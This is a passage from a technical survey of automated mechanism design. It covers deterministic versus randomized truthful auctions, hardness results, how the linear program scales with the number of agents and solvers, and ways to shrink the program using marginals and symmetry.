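| 0 to 0.2 | bidder 1 | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | bidder 1 | 8 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | nobody | – |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | bidder 2 | 6 |
| 0.9 to 1 | bidder 2 | 4 |

Bidder 1 pays $0.2\times5+0.4\times8=4.2$ on average, as in the original lottery. Under the program's payment rule, bidder 1 would pay $4.2/0.6=7$ whenever they won, so a bidder who knew that $r$ was 0.1 would rather bid 5 and pay 5. After the conversion, knowing $r$ gives a bidder no reason to misreport.

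The seller loses no revenue by avoiding lotteries. Each value of $r$ gives a deterministic truthful auction, and the average revenue of these auctions is the best randomized revenue. None of them can earn more than this average, so they all earn it. The auction changes at only finitely many values of $r$, so the seller can fix any $r$ between two of them and use that auction every time.

The conversion preserves every winning probability and average payment, so it works for welfare as well as revenue, and it needs no prior. It also makes the bidders' attitudes to risk irrelevant. *Approximately optimal auctions for correlated bidders*, the journal version, notes that Myerson's optimal auctions for independent values have the same property.

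### Two bidders as a graph without odd rings

Christos Papadimitriou and George Pierrakos had already found a polynomial-time algorithm for the best deterministic two-bidder auction. In *Optimal Deterministic Auctions with Correlated Priors*, they reduce the problem to finding an independent set in a graph. Finding an independent set is what made deterministic design hard for two agents in general, but here the graph has a special form that makes it easy.

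The three-entry example shows how it works. Each possible sale of the item, to a given bidder at a given profile, becomes a vertex. Its weight is the revenue the seller gains by extending sales down to that bidder's value:

- When bidder 2 bids 5, a price of 4 to bidder 1 earns $4\times0.2=0.8$, and a price of 3 earns $3\times0.5=1.5$. The sale to bidder 1 at (4, 5) therefore has weight 0.8, and the sale at (3, 5) has weight 0.7.
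- When bidder 1 bids 4, a price of 5 to bidder 2 earns 1, so that is the weight of the sale to bidder 2 at (4, 5).
- When bidder 1 bids 3, a price of 10 to bidder 2 earns 5 and a price of 5 earns only 4. The sale to bidder 2 at (3, 10) has weight 5, and the sale at (3, 5) has weight 0.

The best sales at each profile add up to $0.7+1+5=6.7$, but no auction can make all three. An auction that sells to bidder 1 at (3, 5) must also sell to bidder 1 at (4, 5), since raising a winning bid can't make it lose. It therefore can't sell to bidder 2 at (4, 5). An edge joins any two sales that conflict like this, and the best auction is the independent set with the largest total weight. Here that set includes both of these sales to bidder 1, for a total of $0.7+0.8+5=6.5$.

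Every edge joins a sale to bidder 1 with a sale to bidder 2, so the graph is bipartite, meaning that its vertices split into two groups with no edges within either. A linear program solves the independent set problem exactly on such graphs. On other graphs, it can overstate the maximum weight by taking half of each vertex. In a triangle whose vertices each have weight 1, an independent set has weight at most 1, but taking half of each vertex gives 1.5. Taking halves can beat the best independent set only if the graph contains a ring with an odd number of vertices, and a bipartite graph has none because any path alternates between the two groups.

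*On the Complexity of Optimal Correlated Auctions and Reverse Auctions* (Gerstgrasser, 2018) later cut the running time of the two-bidder algorithm from order $n^6$ to order $n^3$, where $n$ is the number of possible values for each bidder. For 100 values, that is roughly $10^6$ steps instead of $10^{12}$. Once we know the price bidder 1 faces at each bid of bidder 2, we can take each value of bidder 1 separately and pick the best price for bidder 2 among the profiles where the item is still unsold. The algorithm therefore only has to search over bidder 1's prices. It goes through bidder 2's possible bids one at a time, and for each it needs only the lowest price that bidder 1 faces at any higher bid of bidder 2.

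### Three bidders and a ring of nine profiles

In the two-bidder conversion, each bidder's set of winning numbers starts at one end of an interval and grows inward as their bid rises. A third bidder would have no end to start from, and Dobzinski and colleagues give a three-bidder mechanism for which no assignment of numbers works.

Each bidder's value is 9, 10 or 11. The proof uses nine profiles, which we can arrange in a ring so that each step changes one bidder's value:

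| Profile | Values of bidders 1, 2, 3 | Bidder whose value changes next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 9, 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 9, 9, 11 | 1 |
| 3 | 10, 9, 11 | 3 |
| 4 | 10, 9, 9 | 1 |
| 5 | 11, 9, 9 | 2 |
| 6 | 11, 10, 9 | 1 |
| 7 | 9, 10, 9 | 2 |
| 8 | 9, 11, 9 | 3 |
| 9 | 9, 11, 10 | 2, back to profile 1 |

At each profile, the mechanism tosses a coin to give the item to either the bidder whose value changes on the step before or the bidder whose value changes on the step after. At profile 2, for example, it chooses between bidders 3 and 1. The rules for the remaining profiles keep the whole mechanism truthful.

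Suppose the mechanism were a random draw among deterministic truthful auctions. At profiles 1 and 2, bidder 3 faces the same rival bids and wins half the time, whether their value is 10 or 11. A deterministic truthful auction that sells to bidder 3 at 10 also sells to them at 11. Since bidder 3 is equally likely to win at both values, each auction in the draw must sell to them at both profiles or at neither. The same argument applies to every step of the ring.

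The item always sells at these nine profiles, so if the mechanism were a mixture of deterministic truthful auctions, each auction in the mixture would have to use exactly one of the two steps that meet at each profile. It would then use every second step around the ring, which is impossible because nine is odd. The mechanism is therefore truthful in expectation but is not a mixture of deterministic truthful auctions.

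An example like this needs some bidder with at least three possible values. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that when every bidder has only two, a random draw among deterministic truthful auctions can reproduce any mechanism that is truthful in expectation, however many bidders there are. An auction that sells to a bidder at their low value must also sell to them at their high value, which links two profiles. Each link changes one value from low to high, so it joins a profile with an even number of high values to one with an odd number. The links therefore form a bipartite graph, which has no odd rings.

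### How much more a lottery can earn

The ring doesn't yet show that a lottery earns more money, because some other deterministic auction might earn just as much. Dobzinski and colleagues add a fourth value, 20, and choose a prior for which a lottery does earn more. Each of the nine profiles has probability 4/126. Raising one bidder's value to 20 in any of them gives 18 more distinct profiles, each with probability 5/126.

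In units of 1/126, a seller who sells only to bidders with value 20 earns $20\times5=100$ from each of the 18 profiles, or 1,800 in total. Each step of the ring offers a way to earn more. The bidder whose value changes on that step has either one of the two ordinary values, with a combined weight of 8, or the value 20, with a weight of 5. Selling at the lower ordinary value earns 130 on the three steps where that value is 10, a gain of 30, and 117 on the six steps where it is 9, a gain of 17. No other price below 20 earns as much as 100.

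A randomized seller uses every step with probability ½ and gains

$$\tfrac12(3\times30+6\times17)=96.$$

A deterministic seller can't use two neighbouring steps, because doing so would sell the item twice at the profile the steps share. The seller's best choice is four steps with gains of 30, 30, 17 and 17, for a total of 94. Revenue is therefore $1896/126$ with lotteries and $1894/126$ without, a difference of about 0.1%.

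The difference can be larger. *Limitations of deterministic auction design for correlated bidders* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and Kyropoulou, 2016) constructs a three-bidder prior for which the best deterministic auction earns at most 13/14 (about 93%) of the best randomized revenue. The prior has seven ordinary profiles, in which all values are close to 1. Each comes with a rare profile, called a blocker, in which one bidder's value is enormous and the others' values are unchanged. A blocker might be a thousand times less likely than its ordinary profile, with a value a thousand times higher, so it is worth as much to the seller. Selling to that bidder at the ordinary price would mean giving up the high price in the blocker, so in the ordinary profile the seller offers the item only to the other two bidders.

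The seller earns about 1 from each of the seven blockers, with or without a lottery. A lottery that gives each of the two remaining bidders an even chance also earns about 1 from each of the seven ordinary profiles, for a total of about 14. A deterministic auction earns at most about 13, because odd rings again prevent it from selling in all seven ordinary profiles.

Dobzinski and colleagues prove that for any number of bidders, some deterministic auction earns at least 3/5 of the best randomized revenue, so the best randomized auction earns at most 5/3 times as much as the best deterministic one. Their auction sells only to one of the two highest bidders, and with two bidders the seller has no need to randomize. *On the Approximation Ratio of k-Lookahead Auction* (2011) improves the analysis and raises 3/5 to about 0.622. The largest possible ratio between the two revenues is therefore between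 14/13 (about 1.08) and about 1.61.

### Where the hardness begins

Adding a third bidder makes finding the best deterministic auction NP-hard, but a linear program still finds the best randomized auction in polynomial time. With ten possible values each, three bidders have 1,000 type profiles, and the linear program has about 6,000 unknowns.

Papadimitriou and Pierrakos prove this geometrically. They plot the three bidders' values on three axes, so each profile is a point in space. If the seller offers bidder 1 a price of 7 when the other two make certain bids, bidder 1 wins at every value of 7 or more. These points form a segment parallel to bidder 1's axis, and sales to the other bidders form segments parallel to theirs. If two segments crossed, the auction would sell the item twice at the same profile, so the best deterministic auction is the set of non-crossing segments with the highest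 total expected revenue.

On a flat grid, every crossing is between a horizontal segment and a vertical one, so the two-bidder graph is bipartite. In three dimensions, three segments can cross one another in pairs, and this is enough to encode a hard problem. The proof starts from the problem of making as many clauses as possible true, with up to three terms in each clause. Pierrakos (2013), in *The Complexity of Optimal Auction Design*, gives a revised version that works as follows:

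- Each variable has a "true" segment and a "false" segment that cross, so the auction can include only one of them. This choice sets the variable.
- Each clause has three segments, one for each of its terms, and they all cross one another. The auction can include at most one of them.
- The clause segment for "a" also crosses the "false" segment of a, and the clause segment for "not b" crosses the "true" segment of b. A clause segment is therefore available only if its term is true.

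The auction earns a fixed amount plus a bonus for each true clause, so finding the best auction also finds the best way to set the variables.

The prior also has to prevent unwanted sales, since a point with positive probability could start a segment in any direction. Pierrakos shows how with two bidders. If the profile (1, 1) has probability 1, the seller can earn 1 by selling to either bidder. If half of the probability moves to (3, 1), a price of 3 to bidder 1 earns 1.5 and a price of 1 earns only 1, so the seller no longer has a reason to sell to bidder 1 at (1, 1). The blockers in the later construction prevent unwanted sales with far less added revenue, which gives a stronger result.

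The original proof showed that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 1999/2000 of the best deterministic revenue with three bidders. Caragiannis and colleagues lower this to 63/64, or about 98.4%. In their construction, the best revenue is about 7 times the number of clauses, plus the largest number of clauses that can be true at once. For the type of formula they use, it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where nearly all the clauses can be true at once from cases where barely more than 7/8 of them can. The corresponding revenues per clause are about 8 and $7\tfrac78$, a ratio of 63/64. A longer proof in the paper's 2013 conference version gives a slightly stronger bound of 57/58, or about 98.3%.

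These bounds leave open how well a fast algorithm could do. The deterministic auction that earns at least 0.622 of the best randomized revenue runs in polynomial time. It also earns at least that fraction of the best deterministic revenue, which is never higher than the best randomized revenue. The hardness proofs rule out only guarantees above about 98%.

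## How the linear program grows with the number of agents

The linear program needs a separate lottery for every type profile. Three bidders with ten possible values each have 1,000 profiles, but ten such bidders have ten billion, so Conitzer and Sandholm expected the method to work only for small groups.

### Counting variables and constraints

Suppose there are $n$ agents with $T$ types each, and $|O|$ outcomes. The mechanism is a table with $T^n$ cells, one per type profile. Each cell holds $|O|$ probabilities, so the program has $T^n|O|$ variables, plus $T^n$ equations that make the probabilities in each cell sum to 1.

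To count the incentive constraints for dominant-strategy truthfulness (DSIC), pick an agent ($n$ ways), its true type ($T$), a false type ($T-1$) and the reports of everyone else ($T^{n-1}$). The product is $nT^n(T-1)$. Under Bayesian truthfulness (BIC) the agent averages over the others' types, so the last factor drops out and only $nT(T-1)$ inequalities remain. With four types and four outcomes, the numbers are:

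| Agents | Variables | DSIC inequalities | BIC inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 96 | 24 |
| 5 | 4,096 | 15,360 | 60 |
| 10 | 4,194,304 | 31,457,280 | 120 |
| 20 | about 4.4 trillion | about 66 trillion | 240 |

BIC is much harder than the last column suggests because its inequalities, as in the two-agent program, are fewer but longer. Each BIC inequality contains $2|O|T^{n-1}$ variables. With ten agents, that is 2,097,152 variables, half of all those in the program, while a DSIC inequality contains eight. The BIC and DSIC inequalities have the same total number of coefficients, $2n|O|T^n(T-1)$, or about 252 million for ten agents.

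Although only one type profile occurs in practice, the designer can't wait for the reports and then compute that single cell, because the agents' incentives depend on what they would have got by reporting something else. With 20 agents and four types each, the DSIC constraints compare each cell with 60 others, and each of those with 60 in turn. Changing one agent's report at a time leads from any cell to any other in at most 20 steps, so the constraints link all the cells in the table.

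### The table and the list of outcomes

The outcome function, a table with one lottery per profile, grows exponentially with the number of agents, even if the number of outcomes stays fixed. For example, when twenty people choose among four options, the table has about 1.1 trillion cells.

In some problems the list of outcomes is also enormous, for a different reason. If $n$ bidders compete for $m$ items, each item can go to any bidder or to nobody, so there are $(n+1)^m$ allocations. These two auctions have four types per bidder:

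| Auction | Cells in the table | Outcomes in each cell |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bidders, 1 item | about 1.1 trillion | 21 |
| 2 bidders, 20 items | 16 | about 3.5 billion |

Both programs are too big to solve in the form above, but they need different remedies. When a bidder's value for a bundle is the sum of its values for the items, the program can use each bidder's chance of getting each item instead of the probability of each allocation, as the next section explains. This reduces the number of outcomes but not the number of cells.

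Bidders usually have many types when there are many items, so four types per bidder is a low estimate for the second auction. *On Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design* (Daskalakis and Weinberg, 2018) gives the example of bidders who value each item independently at either \$5 or \$10. With 20 items, each bidder has $2^{20}$ types, about a million, and two bidders have about 1.1 trillion type profiles.

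If values are continuous, the designer has to replace them with a grid, because the program requires a finite list of types. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) describes this approach as very general but hard to scale. Making the grid twice as fine multiplies the number of cells by $2^n$.

### Polynomial in the length of which input

Polynomial time is measured against the length of the input, which here depends mostly on the prior. If the agents' types are independent, the size of the linear program is exponential in the length of the input. With 20 agents, the prior consists of 80 probabilities, four for each agent, and the utilities take another 320 numbers, but the linear program has 4.4 trillion variables.

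If the types of 20 agents are correlated in an arbitrary way, the prior is a joint distribution with up to 1.1 trillion entries. The program has only four times as many variables as the prior has entries, so linear programming takes time polynomial in the size of the prior for any number of agents. This doesn't help a designer with 20 agents, because the prior itself is so large, and the designer could hardly estimate a trillion probabilities.

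A correlated prior can also be short if only a few profiles are possible, which kept the single-item auction program in the previous section small. When types are independent, any combination of the agents' possible types can occur, so these priors are the longest to write out in full, even though they are the easiest to describe. Daskalakis and Weinberg point out that the number of possible profiles is usually exponential in both the number of bidders and the number of items. With one item and two possible values per bidder, $m$ bidders have $2^m$ profiles.

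A large program doesn't prove that the design problem is hard, since the best mechanism may have a short description. Myerson's auction for one item and independent values is easy to run with any number of bidders, although a full table of its outcomes has exponentially many cells. Daskalakis and Weinberg attribute this simplicity to the rule that a higher value never lowers a bidder's chance of winning, which holds under both BIC and DSIC. They add that no equally simple rule holds with several items, and that even such a rule would not make the program manageable.

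### What CPLEX could solve in 2003

Conitzer's thesis contains timings from 2003 for random problems with four types per agent and four outcomes. Each agent's utility for each outcome was a random whole number from 0 to 99. CPLEX solved each program to find the randomized mechanism that maximized welfare without payments. The coefficient counts below follow from the formulas above and include the sum-to-one equations.

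| Agents | Coefficients | DSIC, seconds | BIC, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25,600 | 1.32 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 126,976 | 48.19 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 606,208 | – | 4.39 |
| 7 | 2.8 million | – | 33.32 |
| 8 | 12.8 million | – | over 400 MB |

At five agents the DSIC program took more than 90 times as long as the BIC program, although the two have the same number of coefficients. The likely reason is that with five agents DSIC has 15,360 incentive constraints and BIC has 60, and the methods CPLEX used slow down as the number of constraints rises. The thesis has no DSIC timings beyond five agents. The DSIC time rose 36-fold between four agents and five. At that rate six agents would have taken about half an hour and seven about 18 hours, which is longer than the six hours Conitzer and Sandholm allowed for any run.

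For BIC, memory became the limit before running time did. The software wrote out the whole program explicitly, and any program larger than 400 MB was abandoned. Adding types had much the same effect as adding agents. With four agents, CPLEX took 67.74 seconds for 12 types each, and the program for 14 types each was too large. The largest BIC program CPLEX solved had about 7.4 million coefficients.

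Adding outcomes increased the running time much less. Four agents with four types each and 100 outcomes took 1.56 seconds. The program's size is proportional to the number of outcomes, so 100 outcomes make it 25 times as large as four do. Multiplying each agent's number of types by 25 would make the table 390,625 times as large.

Participation constraints barely affected the running time, but maximizing revenue instead of welfare raised it from 0.12 to 3.47 seconds for a randomized BIC mechanism with four agents. CPLEX found no optimal deterministic DSIC mechanism for revenue within six hours. Random problems may be harder than real ones. The thesis's auction of two items to three bidders with eight types each took 5.90 seconds, while random problems of the same dimensions took 14.28 seconds on average.

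### Solvers that only multiply

The established methods for solving linear programs, simplex and interior-point, repeatedly solve systems of equations by factorizing a matrix. The factors can take far more memory than the program itself. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) measured memory use on 383 test problems with a typical size of 4.9 MB. One standard factorization typically needed another 481 MB, while multiplying the matrix by a vector needed about 1 MB.

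First-order methods use only such multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) carry out in parallel. The leading one, the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, keeps a trial value for every variable and a multiplier for every constraint, like the multipliers that proved the painting mechanism optimal. Applied to a mechanism, each round has two steps:

1. Raise the probability of an outcome in a cell if it would improve the objective after charging for the constraints it strains, and lower it otherwise. Replace any negative probability with zero.
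2. Raise the multiplier on each constraint that the table violates, and lower it, though not below zero, on each inequality that has slack.

The second step uses a point as far beyond the new table as the new table is from the old one. The survey shows why with the small problem of minimizing $(x-3)y$ over $x\ge0$ while maximizing it over $y$, which has the solution $x=3$, $y=0$. Starting from $(2,2)$ with a step size of 0.2, updating both numbers from their old values gives $(1.6,\,1.8)$, which is further from the solution than the start (2.28 against 2.24), and later rounds keep spiralling outwards. If the update to $y$ uses the point beyond the new $x$ instead, the first round gives $(1.6,\,1.64)$, at a distance of 2.16, and later rounds spiral inwards.

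The drawback is that GPU methods are less effective when high accuracy is required. On test problems that had not been simplified beforehand, the best GPU method in the survey was faster on average at a relative error of $10^{-4}$ than the interior-point method of Gurobi, a commercial solver. At $10^{-8}$ it was slower and solved fewer problems.

### How many agents this adds

With four types and four outcomes, the DSIC program for ten agents has about 256 million coefficients. Li, Huang and colleagues (*D-PDLP*, 2026) solved three goods-routing problems with about that many coefficients on a single machine with eight GPUs, in 8 to 29 minutes each. Larger programs need several machines. Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (*Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, 2026) split both the program and its solution across a cluster, so that no single machine has to hold either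 in full during the solve. Their largest problem, also a routing problem, had 13.6 billion variables and 40.8 billion coefficients and took 32 minutes on 76 GPUs.

The program for 13 agents has 21 billion coefficients, so it is within that size. The program for 14 has 91 billion, which is more than twice the record. This table gives the largest number of agents, with four outcomes, whose program has no more coefficients than the largest one solved in each year:

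| Types per agent | 2003 (7.4 million coefficients) | 2026 (40.8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 27 |
| 4 | 7 | 13 |
| 10 | 4 | 7 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |

Making the program about 5,500 times as large allows six more agents if each has four types, but only two more if each has 100. With 20 agents and four types each, the program would need 532 trillion coefficients, about 13,000 times the 2026 record.

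Storing the program more efficiently would allow only one more agent. The incentive constraints repeat the same few utilities, so a specialized solver could store each utility once, but it would still need a value for every variable and a multiplier for every constraint. Under DSIC, that makes 12.6 billion numbers for 14 agents, slightly fewer than in Deza and colleagues' largest problem, and 54 billion for 15.

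Size is also a poor guide to running time. One of Deza and colleagues' test problems, which locates heat sources from temperature readings, has only 125 million coefficients, but solving it took 935,040 rounds and eight hours on eight GPUs. They could not solve a harder version of the same size. Nobody knows how hard the program for a 13-agent mechanism would be for its size. Under DSIC it would have 2.7 billion constraints, about 16 times as many as any program they solved.

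The accuracy limit matters more for mechanisms than for routing. Deza and colleagues accepted most of their solutions at a relative error of $10^{-6}$, and in a mechanism such an error can make some lies slightly profitable. For auctions with independent bidders, where no bidder can gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by lying, Daskalakis and Weinberg give a method that makes the auction exactly BIC and loses revenue of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

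Problems with at most about a dozen agents can still be worth solving. Conitzer points out in his thesis that a small auction can involve as much money as a large one, since two Picassos might sell for as much as a million plane tickets.

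## Shrinking the program when outcomes split into parts or agents are alike

Faster solvers let the linear program handle only a few more agents, but some problems allow a much smaller program with the same optimum. The program can list fewer outcomes in each cell when an outcome consists of separate decisions, and it needs fewer cells when the agents are interchangeable.

### A probability for each decision

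With two bidders and ten items there are $3^{10}=59{,}049$ allocations, and the program needs a probability for each of them in every cell. Conitzer's thesis avoids this when the outcome is a list of issues $(o^1,\dots,o^r)$ and each agent's utility adds up across them:

$$u_i(\theta_i,(o^1,\dots,o^r))=\sum_k u_i^k(\theta_i,o^k).$$

The objective must add up in the same way, as social welfare automatically does. In an auction, the condition holds if a bundle is worth the sum of its items' values to each bidder. A bidder may also care who else gets an item. Items that affect each other's value, such as a flight and a hotel room that are worthless apart, can form a single issue.

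Theorem 50 rests on changing the order of a sum. For fixed reports, let $x(o)$ be the probability of the full outcome $o$. An agent's expected utility is

$$\sum_{o}x(o)\sum_k u_i^k(\theta_i,o^k)=\sum_k\sum_{a\in O^k}\Big[\sum_{o:\,o^k=a}x(o)\Big]u_i^k(\theta_i,a).$$

The bracket is the marginal probability that the lottery picks option $a$ on issue $k$. Expected utility and the objective depend on the lottery only through these marginals, so the program can use them as its variables, with one sum-to-one equation per issue. Any marginals that satisfy these equations come from some lottery, such as one that draws each issue independently, so the smaller program has the same optimum. Ten items with three possible recipients require 30 marginals per type profile instead of 59,049 probabilities. For any fixed number of agents, the program's size is polynomial in the length of this shorter description,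 with or without payments and for DSIC or BIC.

### Why the decisions cannot be designed one by one

Each incentive constraint adds up an agent's gains and losses over all the issues, so a loss on one can offset a gain on another. Suppose a couple must divide a painting, a clock and a piano without payments, and the arbitrator is unsure only about the husband, whose two types are equally likely:

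| | Painting | Clock | Piano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husband, high | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Husband, low | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Wife | 80 | 50 | 0 |

If the arbitrator designs a separate rule for each object, a low husband can get the painting by claiming to be high, and he can get the clock the same way. The best separate rules always give him both objects, and welfare when he is low is only 12.

A joint rule can withhold the piano unless he reports "low". If he lies, he gets the painting and the clock, worth 7 to him, but loses the piano, worth 5. He will therefore tell the truth as long as he gives up no more than 5 of his own value. The wife can have the painting, which raises welfare in this case to 88, but not the clock as well. A lottery that also gives her the clock a third of the time raises welfare to 103.67.

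Choosing what a low husband gives up is a knapsack problem, with the piano's value as the weight limit. Conitzer's thesis uses this construction to prove that the deterministic problem with many issues is NP-complete, even with two options per issue and a single reporting agent who has two types. The randomized program for $r$ such issues has only $4r$ marginals.

Designing each part separately can also be suboptimal when payments are allowed. Hart and Nisan (2012), in *Approximate Revenue Maximization with Multiple Items*, consider a buyer who values each of two items at 1 or 2, independently and with equal probability. The best price for a single item earns 1, so selling separately earns 2. Offering only the pair, at a price of 3, earns $3\times\tfrac34=2.25$, the most any mechanism can earn. A buyer who values the first item at 1 then gets it only if they value the second at 2, and separate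 rules can't make the allocation of one item depend on the buyer's value for the other.

The best joint design isn't always a bundle. If each item's value is 0 or 1 with equal probability, selling the items separately earns 1 on average, while selling them as a bundle earns 0.75. If each value is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, the best menu offers either item for 2 or both for 3.

Joint design can gain much more when the same decision recurs many times. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) proves that the efficiency lost to keeping agents truthful becomes negligible when a mechanism links many independent copies of a problem. The mechanism makes each agent report each preference as often as the prior predicts. With 100 paintings, for example, each spouse would have to claim a strong attachment to exactly 20. The linear program for finding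 the best linked mechanism is too large to solve, because each spouse then has $2^{100}$ types, and using marginals reduces only the number of outcomes.

### Turning marginals back into a draw

When each bidder's values for the items add up, the seller can draw a recipient for each item separately. Dobzinski and colleagues also split the payment by item, so that nobody pays for something they didn't get. Suppose a bidder values two items at 6 and 2, gets them with probabilities 0.5 and 1, and must pay 4 on average. The expected value is 5, so the seller charges 80% of the value of each item delivered, which is 4.8 for the first and 1.6 for the second. The average payment is $0.5\times4.8+1.6=4$, and no price exceeds the item's value.

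Separate draws can waste items if each bidder wants only one, because the same bidder may win two. The program can still use the probability that each bidder gets each item, with the extra condition that a bidder's probabilities sum to at most 1. Suppose the solution is:

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Bidder 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The seller can give A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2 with probability 0.5, do the reverse with probability 0.2, give only B to bidder 1 with probability 0.1, give only B to bidder 2 with probability 0.1, and otherwise sell nothing. This reproduces all four numbers, and no bidder gets two items. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, such a mixture exists for any table whose rows and columns each sum to at most 1, and an algorithm can find it in polynomial time. Daskalakis and Weinberg extend the method to a bidder who wants up to $C$ items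 by replacing that bidder with $C$ copies.

With other preferences, a solution may satisfy every limit on the items and still not correspond to any random draw over allocations. Dobzinski and colleagues give an example with three items and three bidders, each of whom wants a different pair and values it at 1. Giving every bidder their pair half the time uses each item exactly once on average, for a total value of 1.5. But any two pairs share an item, so the seller can give only one bidder their pair, and the maximum total value is 1.

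### Richer valuations make the problem hard

In an OXS valuation, a bidder has several needs, each of which one item can meet. Items may differ in how well they meet a need, and a bundle is worth the total value of the best matching of its items to needs. A bidder with one need wants only one item, and a bidder with a separate need for each item values a bundle at the sum of its items' values. The class contains both easy cases, but in general an item's worth depends on what else the bidder gets.

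Dobzinski and colleagues prove that finding the best randomized mechanism for OXS valuations is NP-hard, even with one bidder who has two types. Let the high type have probability $\pi$ and value every bundle at least as much as the low type does. The seller offers the low type a bundle $B$ for its full value $v_L(B)$. The high type could take that offer and gain $v_H(B)-v_L(B)$, so the seller must leave it that much when selling it everything. Revenue is therefore

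$$\pi\,v_H(\text{all})+v_L(B)-\pi\,v_H(B),$$

and the seller's problem is to find the bundle that maximizes $v_L(B)-\pi v_H(B)$. If values add up, the seller can decide this item by item.

To see why OXS valuations make the problem hard, let the items be the edges of a graph. The low type has six needs, each worth 1, and any edge can meet any of them. The high type has probability 1/6 and one need for each vertex, worth 6, which any edge touching that vertex can meet. The best mechanism chooses the low type's bundle to maximize the low type's value minus one sixth of the high type's value. If four vertices are all joined to one another, their six edges give $6-4=2$. If the graph contains no such group, no bundle gives more than 1. So the best mechanism shows whether the graph contains a fully connected group of four, and the same construction works for groups of any size. Deciding whether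 a graph contains such a group is NP-complete when the group's size is part of the input.

Lotteries don't help, because with two such types some optimal mechanism is deterministic. Maximizing welfare, by contrast, is easy for OXS bidders.

This result leaves open whether a fast algorithm could come close to the optimum. With only two types, a fast algorithm can always earn half the optimal revenue by selling everything at one type's full value, using whichever type's price brings in more expected revenue. *On the (in)-approximability of Bayesian Revenue Maximization for a Combinatorial Buyer* (Collina and Weinberg, 2020) largely answers the question for a related class of buyers. These buyers add up item values, but only over sets that satisfy a rule more general than "at most $C$ items". With $m$ items and up to $m$ types, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee noticeably more than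 a fraction $1/m$ of the best revenue, unless fast randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP. The paper also proves that, for a wide range of valuation classes, maximizing revenue is essentially as hard as maximizing the difference between two valuations.

### Counting agents instead of naming them

The remaining difficulty is the number of type profiles. If the agents are interchangeable, the program doesn't need a cell for every profile. Agents are interchangeable when they have the same possible types and utilities, exchanging any two of them leaves the prior unchanged, and the objective treats them alike. Their types may still be correlated.

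For the two spouses, tossing a coin to choose between a mechanism and its mirror image gave a symmetric mechanism. With $n$ agents, the designer can average a truthful mechanism over all $n!$ ways of exchanging the agents' roles. Each relabelled mechanism is truthful and has the same expected objective. Every constraint is linear, so the average satisfies them all, and its objective is unchanged. Relabelling the average only reorders its terms, so the average treats all the agents alike. Some optimal mechanism is therefore symmetric, and the program can search only symmetric mechanisms.

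A symmetric mechanism needs to know only how many agents have each type. With $n$ agents and $T$ types there are

$$\binom{n+T-1}{T-1}$$

such classes. Ten agents with four types have 286 classes, compared with 1,048,576 profiles. If they are choosing among four common options, such as sites for a park, the program has 1,144 variables instead of about four million. An agent deciding whether to lie also needs to consider only how many of the other nine have each type, so DSIC takes 2,640 inequalities instead of 31 million. For 20 agents, the program shrinks from 532 trillion coefficients to about 155,000.

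The saving depends on having few types, since twenty agents with ten types each still have about ten million classes. The agents don't all have to be alike. Two groups of five agents, alike within each group and with four types per agent, have $56^2=3{,}136$ classes.

### The painting with more heirs

Suppose $n$ heirs, instead of two spouses, want the painting. Each is low with probability 0.8 and has the same utilities as before, and burning the painting costs every heir 10. Joint ownership is again worth the same as an even lottery, so we can leave it out. There are $n+1$ classes, one for each possible number of high heirs. In class $h$, let $H_h$, $L_h$ and $b_h$ be the probabilities that the painting goes to a high heir, goes to a low heir, or burns. Heirs of the same type share their probability equally, so a low heir who sees $h$ high reports from the others has no reason to lie if

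$$\frac{2L_h}{n-h}-10b_h\;\ge\;\frac{2H_{h+1}}{h+1}-10b_{h+1}.$$

With ten heirs, the program has 31 variables and 20 incentive constraints under DSIC, instead of 11,264 and 10,240.

For three heirs we can solve it by hand. As with two spouses, the arbitrator never gives the painting to a low heir when somebody reports high, and the constraints on low heirs hold with equality:

| High heirs | Probability | Chance of burning | Otherwise goes to |
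|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.512 | 0 | any heir, at random |
| 1 | 0.384 | 1/9 | the high heir |
| 2 | 0.096 | 19/99 | either high heir, at random |
| 3 | 0.008 | 8/33 | any heir, at random |

Expected welfare is 41.63, compared with 49.82 if the arbitrator knew the types. Multipliers of 5.179, 1.223 and 0.0975 on the three constraints prove that no DSIC mechanism does better.

### Symmetry among items

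Daskalakis and Weinberg prove the averaging result for auctions in general, covering symmetries among bidders, among items, or both. The size of their program for interchangeable bidders grows polynomially with the number of bidders if the number of items and the number of possible values per item stay fixed. Two items worth \$5 or \$10 give each bidder four types, so ten bidders again have 286 classes. With five such items, each bidder has 32 types and the ten bidders have about 1.1 billion classes.

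Their program for interchangeable items instead fixes the number of bidders and the number of values per item. The bidders may differ, and item values may be correlated, as when each bidder wants only the caps of a favourite baseball team and every team is equally likely to be the favourite. With two bidders and 20 items worth \$5 or \$10, each item has one of four pairs of values, so 1,771 classes replace 1.1 trillion profiles.

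Even after counting by class, each bidder can still lie in about a million ways. Daskalakis and Weinberg remove most of these lies with a property called strong monotonicity. In a symmetric BIC mechanism, a bidder is at least as likely to get an item worth \$10 to them as one worth \$5, since otherwise they could gain by swapping the two values in their report. The program includes this property as a constraint. A lie that ranks a \$5 item above a \$10 item is then never better than the same lie with the two values exchanged, so only lies that keep the bidder's true order need checking. If we ignore item names, these lies differ only in how many items the bidder reports as high, which leaves 21 possible reports. A similar argument works under DSIC if it compares only items that each other bidder values equally.

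When all bidders and items are alike and values are independent, finding the optimal DSIC mechanism takes polynomial time if any two of the numbers of bidders, items and possible values are fixed. However, *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* proves that the problem is #P-hard even with two items when the number of possible values can grow.

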